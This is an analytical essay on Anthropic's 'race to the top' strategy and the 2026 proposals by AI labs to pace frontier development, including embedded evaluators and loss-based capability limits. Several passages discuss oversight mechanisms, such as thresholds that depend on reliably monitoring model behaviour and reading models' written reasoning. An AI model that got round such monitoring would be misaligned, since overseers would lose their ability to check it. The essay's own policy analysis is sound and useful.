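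Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded to the criticism by saying that the draft left out some of what the company would like to see become law. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) prints his statement. In his November essay, Amodei left states free to go further and wrote that obeying AI legislation should not protect a company from lawsuits. The second point could be expensive for Anthropic, because protection from lawsuits is one of the most valuable things a company can get from regulation.

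#### Amodei's list

Amodei accepts that people can suggest an ulterior motive for every item on his list. For each choice, the table shows the drawback and the most obvious commercial reason for making it.

| Anthropic's choice | Cost | Possible commercial reason |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting California's SB 53 | Political risk when AI regulation was unpopular | Rivals must publish safety frameworks, as Anthropic already did |
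| Strict filters on biology | Customers in biomedical science | Avoids blame for an attack |
| Holding back Mythos | Much of a lead of several months | Publicity, and early access for large partners |
| Asking for government power to block models | Public attacks | A high bar for using the power |
| Refusing the military's terms | Federal business | Popularity with consumers |
| Supporting limits on chip exports | Friction with suppliers | Slows Chinese competitors |
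| Refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies | Short-term revenue | Makes Claude harder to copy |
| Publishing long reports on risk | Staff time | Shows how capable the models are |
| Giving 5 percent of stock to a public-benefit fund | Shareholders' money | Goodwill close to the stock-market listing |

Almost anything a company does has some commercial reason, so filling in the last column proves little. It is more useful to ask whether the commercial benefit could cover the cost. In the military dispute, it probably could not. Analysts at Fudan University treat Anthropic's limits on military use as part of its brand, but there are much cheaper ways to get good publicity. Anthropic's refusal to lift the limits led to a presidential directive telling federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the company said in court that the government's response would cost it billions of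 dollars in 2026 revenue.

Export controls are harder to judge. Nvidia, whose chips Anthropic needs, told Fortune (2025) that lobbying for "regulatory capture" against freely available models was "not a 'race to the top'". Nvidia would like to sell chips in China, so its complaint has a commercial explanation too. Anthropic annoyed a supplier, but it is unclear whether this hurt the company more than holding back Chinese competitors helped it.

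Amodei says his list far outweighs Calvin's, but the two lists cover different things. Most of the items on his list lost Anthropic revenue, allies or customers, while Calvin's first four are about speed. A company can give up a lot of money on principle and still push its rivals to go faster. The Mythos delay is the only item on Amodei's list that gave up much of a lead, and Anthropic could still use the model for research while it postponed sales.

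The delays of November 2026 bear more directly on speed, but critics find them too small. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the race to driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Amodei's 14-day wait slows the car to about 85. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would reach the capability level that worries him. Six waits would add up to 84 days, during which Anthropic could continue capabilities research with older models. But 84 days is longer than the lead some observers expect Anthropic to have, so the company would be taking a competitive risk if no rival did the same.

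So Anthropic does accept losses for safety, and some have been large. It has less of a record of giving up its position in the race, which is the kind of loss that matters most to the dispute.

### OpenAI made the same argument

If it is right for a careful company to join the race, it should be right for other companies that sincerely think they are careful. OpenAI reasoned this way before Anthropic existed. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email later became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

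When OpenAI opened that December as a non-profit, its founders wrote that the world would need a leading research institution able to put a good outcome for all above its self-interest. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI added that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. These documents contain most of the premises behind Anthropic: that others will build powerful AI anyway, that a well-meaning builder can make the outcome better, and that it has to be at the frontier to do so.

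Amodei worked at OpenAI when it published the charter. He and his co-founders later stopped trusting the company to live up to it, and they left to start a competitor. If they were right about OpenAI, the argument had already been used once to justify building a company that was not careful enough. OpenAI went on to release ChatGPT, which did more than any other product to start the commercial race.

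A defender can answer that Anthropic need not misjudge itself as OpenAI did. Nobody knows how Google would have behaved without a competitor, and OpenAI did useful safety work, including early research on training models with human feedback. But some of OpenAI's founders were surely as sincere in 2015 as Anthropic's were in 2021. One precedent can't show that the argument always fails, but it does show that people can start a lab because they believe the argument and still misjudge what the lab will become.

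If four labs each claim to be the most careful, at least three are wrong. An outsider who knows only that a lab makes this claim should give it at most a one-in-four chance of being true, so Anthropic needs evidence that sets it apart. It has some, since even CA23, who opposes its strategy, finds its models less prone to everyday misbehaviour than OpenAI's. But in August 2026 OpenAI held back work on its Astra model while Anthropic was saying that its own models did not require a pause. A month later, according to TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, Altman put off OpenAI's stock-market listing because of safety, saying that "right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public." Anthropic went ahead with its own listing. Anyone who thinks restraint justifies a place in the lead should have given OpenAI some credit at the time.

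OpenAI's charter also promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that shares its values if that project comes close to building human-level AI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A company that would accept the careful-builder argument from a rival should be willing to make such a promise. Anthropic doesn't seem to have made one. Its closest commitment is to match rivals' safeguards in some circumstances while it keeps competing.

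Anthropic could reply that OpenAI's promise has proved worthless, because OpenAI decides for itself which projects qualify and has never said that Anthropic does. That is a good reason to have an outside body judge when the condition is met, and Anthropic's own promise to stop has the same problem.

### Predictions that could have failed

Evidence can support a theory only if some possible outcomes would count against it. If the race-to-the-top theory is right, rivals should adopt a practice sooner because Anthropic did. It would count against the theory if rivals adopted other practices just as quickly as those Anthropic pioneered, dropped practices that Anthropic kept, or copied Anthropic no more when it led than when it trailed.

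Rivals' safety frameworks are a poor test because, as Philipp Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics*, shared pressure from regulators could also explain them. Practices that no regulator had asked for are a better test, and by Amodei's own account no rival has copied Anthropic's refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies.

One of Anthropic's early predictions did come true, but it supports the critics' case. The company held back the first Claude partly because it feared starting a race, as Amodei also told the Council on Foreign Relations. ChatGPT's release soon showed that one company's product can speed up everyone else.

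Anthropic's prediction about safety was less accurate. The company considers the effect of its 2023 safety policy on rivals a partial disappointment, and it responded by loosening the policy. It may be right to keep the wider race-to-the-top theory, since one disappointing practice doesn't refute it. But if Anthropic counts rivals copying its safety framework as evidence for the theory, and never counts their failure to copy its promises to pause as evidence against it, the theory can only gain support.

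Anthropic told investors early on that nobody would be able to catch the leaders of 2025 and 2026. That forecast also looks wrong now that rivals match its models within weeks. It was a forecast about business, but the race-to-the-top argument relies on the same company's estimates of how careful and influential it is.

The 14-day wait could be a cleaner test. No law requires it, Anthropic was at or near the front when it announced it, and a rival could copy it without giving up much. If no other frontier company adopts a waiting period by the end of 2027 without a law requiring it, believers in the race to the top should become less confident. If two or three do, and their staff or recruits asked for it, critics should give the theory more credit. Amodei could commit to some version of this test now. He says the effect follows almost without fail, so he should also have many past examples,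 and he could publish one with the dates when recruits began to cite the practice and when rivals adopted it.

Critics need to make predictions too. Someone who calls it greed when Anthropic releases a model and marketing when it delays one has a theory that no evidence could refute. Karpf made a testable prediction in September, when he wrote that Amodei's proposals "are all subject to revision if-and-when they get in Anthropic's way". Since then Anthropic has given its outside evaluators less access than it promised, which fits his prediction, but it has also delayed a training run with rivals close behind, which doesn't. The prediction would clearly fail if Anthropic extended that delay after a competitor had overtaken it.

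### The timing of the share offering

Some critics think the timing reveals Anthropic's motive. Fudan University's analysts note that Anthropic filed confidentially for its stock-market listing on June 1, 2026, a week after investors valued it at $965 billion. On June 4 it published the report calling for a way to slow AI development, and on June 9 it released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The analysts describe safety as Anthropic's main way of standing out and an important reason for its high valuation. They also point out that the figures Anthropic used to show danger, such as the share of its code that Claude writes, showed investors how advanced the company was.

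Others read the September essay the same way. Carolina Milanesi, an industry analyst, told TheWrap that "safety credibility is the thing public investors are being asked to pay for". These critics make a good case that Anthropic profits from talking about danger. The timing of its warnings is weaker evidence, because Anthropic talks about danger so often. If it published one major warning a month, on a random day, the chance of a warning within three days of any given financial event would be about 23 percent. In a year with three such events, a funding round, a filing and a listing, the chance that at least one fell that close to a warning would be about 55 percent.

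Amodei's defenders have a stronger answer than coincidence, because he was working on the risks of AI in 2016 and warned the US Senate about them in 2023, long before the listing. The September essay followed the attack on Hugging Face, which Anthropic did not cause. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", though companies have a legal duty to disclose such risks. If the listing had been the reason for the warnings, they should have faded once Anthropic had its money. But eleven days after trading began on November 19, Amodei announced the longer delay in training and asked Congress for rules much stricter than Anthropic's own.

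A sceptic can point out that the company still had reason to please investors, because its shares had dipped below their offer price of $83 the week before, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. But delaying the next model would please investors only if they value safety. If they do, the Fudan analysts have found one of the market-like forces that Amodei relies on, and rivals who want a high valuation have a reason to become safer. However, investors reward a reputation for safety, which a company can earn by warning people as well as by slowing down. In June, for example, Anthropic warned everybody and released two models within five days.

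Some critics also complain that the rules Amodei wants would favour Anthropic. President Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* answers with the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation for their own benefit. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that the outside evaluators and pacing rules Amodei called for in September would favour large companies, which can bear the burden of regulation more easily than start-ups. It adds that the testing group METR gets some of its money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Amodei's sister. Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it.

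These are good reasons for governments to choose and pay the evaluators, but weaker reasons to do without evaluators, because a rule can help Anthropic's business and still make a catastrophe less likely. Seat belt laws, for example, were still a good idea even though they suited the companies that already fitted seat belts.

Karpf's simplest objection, that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public", is harder to answer than the one about dates. Anthropic's best reply is that the $81 billion it raised pays for the computing power that keeps a careful company at the frontier. That would be a good reason to go public if the race-to-the-top argument is sound. But the reply assumes this, so going public can't also be evidence that Anthropic's leaders have tested the argument against their own interests.

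## How distrust of rivals affects agreements to slow down

Anthropic's defence of its share offering and much of the case for its staying in the lead depend on the assumption that its competitors are less careful than it is. A company that needs this belief has a reason to keep it, and the belief makes the company less willing to join its competitors in slowing down. Zarkesh, the former Anthropic researcher, treats this as a drawback of the company's strategy, along with the acceleration the strategy causes.

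### One estimate with two uses

In the break-even calculation, rivals had a risk of 0.20, and a much more careful lab could speed up the field enough to raise every risk by 20 percent before it did more harm than good. If the rivals' risk is really 0.14 and nothing else changes, that 20 percent break-even point falls to about 9 percent. If the rivals are as careful as the lab, at 0.12, it falls to 3.4 percent, and the only remaining benefit comes from the practices the rivals copy.

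A lab's opinion of its rivals also affects whether it will agree to slow down with them. In the two-player race models, a developer usually holds back only if it thinks its rival is likely to do so too. A lab that comes to trust its rivals less therefore sees more reason to lead and less reason to make a deal. Nobody can measure how careful the rivals are, so a lab that misjudges them has little evidence to correct its mistake.

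A company that tests its models carelessly isn't necessarily acting in bad faith, and it might still keep an agreement that inspectors can check. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles in 1972 despite distrusting each other, partly because satellites let each side count the other's launchers. Distrust does the most damage to agreements that are hard to check, and much of what happens inside an AI company is hard to check.

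### Zarkesh's letter

At Anthropic, Zarkesh first trained models to operate computers and later rose to lead an internal team that built research infrastructure. Zarkesh left partly because of a loss of confidence that the world was better off because Anthropic existed. In a letter published on November 26 and updated on December 1, Zarkesh accepts that the company's founding premise was sincere and that it still selects altruistic people, but argues that the trouble grows out of that altruism.

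If employees think Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, they have an unselfish reason to keep it ahead and can more easily justify compromises on safety. Zarkesh was disturbed by how hard it was to get approval for any decision that might let Anthropic fall behind. For example, the company reversed a decision to end zero data retention, under which it keeps no record of what business customers send to its models.

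Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by saying that it doesn't trust others to lead. Zarkesh argues that this gives it an incentive to think badly of its rivals, especially Altman and OpenAI, because a kinder view would make it harder "to justify its own acceleration on safety grounds". Individuals have the same incentive. People who have built their identity on altruism find it very uncomfortable to think their work may be harmful, so "becoming less cynical about other people means becoming less comfortable with your own actions". Zarkesh believes that Anthropic's "dogmatic and hawkish views" of its competitors and of China have held back cooperation between companies and between countries.

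In the letter, Zarkesh also gives Anthropic a great deal of credit, calling the outside evaluators, the delayed training run and the transfer of researchers to safety work "meaningful unilateral sacrifices". Zarkesh doesn't ask the company to close, and argues that it is in an extraordinary position to influence AI for the better and can defend its existence without a low opinion of everyone else.

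Zarkesh's letter is more convincing about distrust as a motive than about its effects. It gives no example of Anthropic refusing an offer out of distrust or of a negotiation failing because of it, though someone who ran research infrastructure might not have seen one. Zarkesh also spent the three months after leaving in hundreds of conversations with staff at other labs, AI safety people and journalists, which may have corrected some shared assumptions but introduced others. Still, few people leave Anthropic, so the letter is hard to replace as testimony about how it feels to hold the belief from inside.

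Some of the distrust is also reasonable. OpenAI dissolved its team for controlling superhuman AI and released Astra after testers told the company they could not determine whether the model was safe. An Anthropic employee may think poorly of OpenAI because of decisions like these.

OpenAI has a similar incentive. In February 2026 Anthropic ran a Super Bowl advertisement mocking OpenAI's plan to put advertising in ChatGPT, and Altman replied that it was "on brand for Anthropic doublespeak", according to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*. Altman has also warned of people so frightened by AI's risks that they would trade away a lot of liberty for safety, which SiliconANGLE took as a thinly veiled reference to Amodei. He justifies OpenAI's place in the race partly by the danger of one company holding too much power. That argument is stronger the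 more OpenAI's staff suspect Anthropic of wanting such power, just as Anthropic's is stronger the more its staff suspect OpenAI of carelessness.

### The September plan and the answers to it

The events of autumn 2026 allow a rough test. If distrust governed these companies, they should have ignored or picked apart one another's proposals.

In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* linked to an open letter that employees of AI labs had published in July, and proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains models and the finished products. Amodei calls this step key to making any promise to slow down verifiable. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards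 and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that those governments comply.

Only the first step had an immediate downside for Anthropic, since it meant showing outsiders trade secrets and possible embarrassments. Amodei wanted the coordinated part to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". So he offered to act alone where a rival's bad faith would do Anthropic little harm and asked others to join where it would do more, which is a sensible order for someone who distrusts his rivals but still wants a deal.

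Altman matched the first step the same day. A few days later, Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reported his longer reply, in which he said that OpenAI had begun to write a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe enough, before any large reinforcement learning run that it expected to make a model much more capable. Altman hoped that other labs would build on this. He thought that older policies such as the RSP had dealt mostly with releasing finished models and too little with developing them. He accepted that safety cases and monitoring would slow OpenAI down, but insisted that pacing did not mean stopping. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also welcomed "deliberate pacing".

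Amodei and Altman differed over the law. Competitors who agree to hold back a product can break antitrust rules, and Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. Altman saw no need to wait for an exemption or legislation, and he wanted official help mainly with international coordination. A company that distrusted its rivals might well ask the government to step in first, but so would one that was worried about antitrust law. Amodei's position is therefore poor evidence for Zarkesh's theory. According to thezvi in *AI #188*, the White House accord at the end of September removed some of the difficulty by allowing the labs to meet and agree on safety standards.

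Their conduct gave both sides reasons for doubt. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, but by early November *The Washington Post* noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both continued to release advanced models, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its call for pacing "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". A securities lawyer would want that disclosure, but a rival deciding whether to slow down would also notice it.

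### A number for writing limits

An agreement to slow down needs a way to measure how far a company has gone. On November 22, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and published the company's figures from GPT-3.5 onwards.

The measure is pretraining loss, which Pachocki also calls log-perplexity. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token by giving a probability to each possibility. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Better predictions lower the loss. Researchers calculate it on text they have kept out of the training data, and OpenAI uses part of its own computer code for this. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, it can be converted into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gives to the right token.

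| Log-perplexity | Probability given to the right token | What Pachocki links to this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | New abilities that he expects but cannot name |

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements. Small changes in loss go with large changes in ability, and he stresses that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as finding a successor to the current method of reading the reasoning that models write out. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that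 he set no first limit and no date.

Pachocki admits that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. Zarkesh, who has worked inside a frontier lab, ranks such numbers among the industry's most closely guarded secrets. The letter calls the disclosure "a true olive branch" because OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. It adds that OpenAI may also think a limit based on loss would suit its competitive position.

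The measure has serious gaps. Pachocki concedes that labs use different test data, that nobody knows how low the loss can go, and that the measure misses what models gain by reasoning step by step. The last gap is the worst for a limit based on loss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that OpenAI's published curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, although OpenAI developed reasoning models in that time. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would have restricted almost none of the progress between the two models.

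Microsoft was the first big company to respond. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, reported that its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, which OpenAI let Microsoft use. That score was close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The figures are comparable because the two companies divide text into tokens in the same way. Suleyman warned that labs that divide text differently would need another unit, such as bits per byte of text. Google DeepMind researchers raised the more basic objection that a low score does not prove a model accurate.

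The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for sharing, adding "More than Anthropic did!" Ajeya Cotra of METR hoped that other companies would follow. thezvi called on Anthropic to publish its own figures or explain why the measure was bad. He complained that the company preferred capability tests but had not named one. He acknowledged that Anthropic had an excuse, because it was in the quiet period after its share offering until December 14, when securities law makes new disclosures risky.

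### The two essays of November 30

In his second essay, Amodei asked for legislation and named five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that companies would assess a model's risks before training it, before using it internally, and before selling it, and that a regulator could ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous. In his essay, Amodei also announced Anthropic's six-week delay as the company's own first step.

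A few hours later Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, and society could adjust those limits as safeguards improve. Developers would have to show adequate protections before crossing each threshold, and crossing the first would depend on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

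OpenAI's argument for common standards started from its own September pause. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI described making a costly choice without knowing whether other labs held themselves to comparable standards. This uncertainty is a milder problem than the one Zarkesh describes, since a company that doesn't suspect its rivals of bad intent may still hesitate to pause because it can't see what they are doing. The Greek report also notes that OpenAI didn't specify who would enforce the limits or what part governments would play, and that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's loss figures.

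The proposals would have different disadvantages for the labs that made them. Suppose one lab is two months ahead of another. If both must stop at the same threshold, the leader waits there while the follower catches up, and they restart level. If each lab must instead wait 90 days before using a new model to help build the next, both are delayed by 90 days and the leader keeps its two-month lead.

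Amodei's proposed speed limit belongs to the second type, so it would hurt a leading company less. But it would slow Anthropic considerably if METR is right that most of the company's recent speed-up comes from its own AI. OpenAI's thresholds would hurt whichever company is ahead in pretraining, and the published figures don't show which one that is, because most labs test on different data. Each company favoured a rule it could probably accept, as Zarkesh expected. This doesn't prove bad faith, since a company would be foolish to propose a rule it couldn't accept.

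Anthropic answered OpenAI's disclosure on December 4, twelve days after Pachocki's article and ten days before its quiet period was due to end. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's own pretraining loss curve, "responding in kind", and said he was eager to collaborate on shared measures. He also identified three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss, and wrote that a complete system would have to make up for them. He pointed out that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining.

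Zarkesh had predicted that reasonable arguments would turn up against almost any mechanism, and that even Anthropic would struggle to tell them apart from its competitive interests. The drawbacks Kaplan raised fit that prediction, but they are weak evidence of distrust, because Pachocki had listed similar weaknesses in his own proposal. The disclosure itself counts against the strong version of the theory, in which Anthropic is determined to think badly of OpenAI, because Anthropic had a legal excuse to say nothing until mid-December and didn't use it.

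In these months the two companies quickly matched each other's openness, first on evaluators and then on loss, but they had not agreed on a limit that would stop either of them. A company can disclose something at modest risk and wait to see whether the other follows. Accepting a limit alone is dangerous, so a limit needs the trust or inspection that the disclosures were supposed to build. Distrust probably explains part of why they had not agreed on one, but competition law and the lack of a good measure could also explain much of it.

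This exchange also bears on the race to the top. OpenAI went first on loss, critics embarrassed Anthropic for lagging, and Anthropic followed. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) infers from Zarkesh's letter that Anthropic's good example has limited reach if rival labs don't trust the company. Staff at another company who regard Anthropic's safety practices as marketing have little reason to copy them unless customers or recruits demand it.

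### Distrust of China

Distrust affects agreements with China more than agreements among American companies, because the American companies have fewer ways to check what Chinese developers do. Amodei still rejects a halt, partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. But he has asked for coordination with China on safety and praised the new hotline for reporting incidents.

Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, thinks Amodei relies far too little on negotiating with China. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show the Chinese government that America is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race whatever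 happened, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

Lifland and Amodei both fear that China may race. Lifland would find out by offering it a deal, while Amodei would have American companies keep developing AI in the meantime. If Amodei is too pessimistic about China, his approach is less likely to reveal the mistake. Anthropic has evidence for its suspicion, since it caught Chinese developers copying Claude. But this shows that some companies break a competitor's rules for profit, and is weak evidence of whether their government would honour a treaty about a danger to itself.

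### Did racing give the call its weight?

Anthropic's supporters can draw the opposite conclusion from the same record. They can argue that Anthropic made the most influential call to slow down, and that it was influential because the company was in the race and, unlike a campaigner, had a lab it could open to inspectors. Free Press Journal credits Amodei's September essay with setting off a rare wave of agreement among rival chief executives.

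OpenAI's history makes this reading doubtful. In May 2023, when GPT-4 had no close rival, OpenAI suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the leading developers might agree to cap the yearly growth of frontier capability. It also proposed an international authority that could inspect the largest projects, as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities. The leading company was therefore calling for something very like pacing, but no cap followed. Amodei thinks that slowing down made little sense at the time.

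By September 2026 the models were far more dangerous, the attack on Hugging Face had frightened the industry, and the labs' own employees had spoken up. These changes probably did more than Anthropic's rank to make others take its call seriously. Its position did affect the form of the reply, because Altman could match a concrete commitment at once. But the call produced only agreement that limits are a good idea, not an actual limit, which makes it harder to credit Anthropic's lead with more.

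### Tegmark's case for binding law

Max Tegmark accuses the companies of stalling regulation and blames them for having to trust one another. "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place," he told Axios after Anthropic loosened its safety policy. He argues that the race might never have escalated under binding rules. He says all of the labs gave in to their incentives, and calls Anthropic "the most striking one" because it had talked the most about safety.

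A law that binds every developer lets a careful company slow down without first deciding whether its rivals are honest, and it removes much of the reason to distrust them. A company that resists such a law helps create the conditions it cites as a reason to race.

The charge of stalling fits some of Anthropic's conduct but not all of it. The company endorsed SB 53, and Amodei asked the US Senate for regulation in 2023 and publicly fought the 2025 attempt to stop states from regulating AI before any federal law existed. thezvi strongly agrees with the November essay's positions on state laws and liability, though he criticises much else in it. The weakening of SB 1047 and the feeble federal draft of 2026 support the charge.

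It is harder to say whether earlier laws would have prevented the race. An American law passed in 2023 would not have bound Chinese developers, and legislators might have aimed it at the wrong dangers. But it could have provided the government with inspectors and legal powers by 2026, when the companies were trying to improvise both.

Law also doesn't remove the need for good faith. thezvi worries that xAI or Meta could produce risk reports that satisfied the rules but revealed little, and that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google could do the same if they chose. Zarkesh expects judgement calls to remain even with evaluators inside every lab, so each company would still have to believe that the others were trying to keep to the spirit of the agreement. Tegmark thinks lawmakers could start with a simpler law requiring companies to test whether their models push people towards self-harm, since politicians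 of both American parties are alarmed about chatbots and children. He thinks this law could lead to wider tests, and that it would break "the taboo that AI must always be unregulated".
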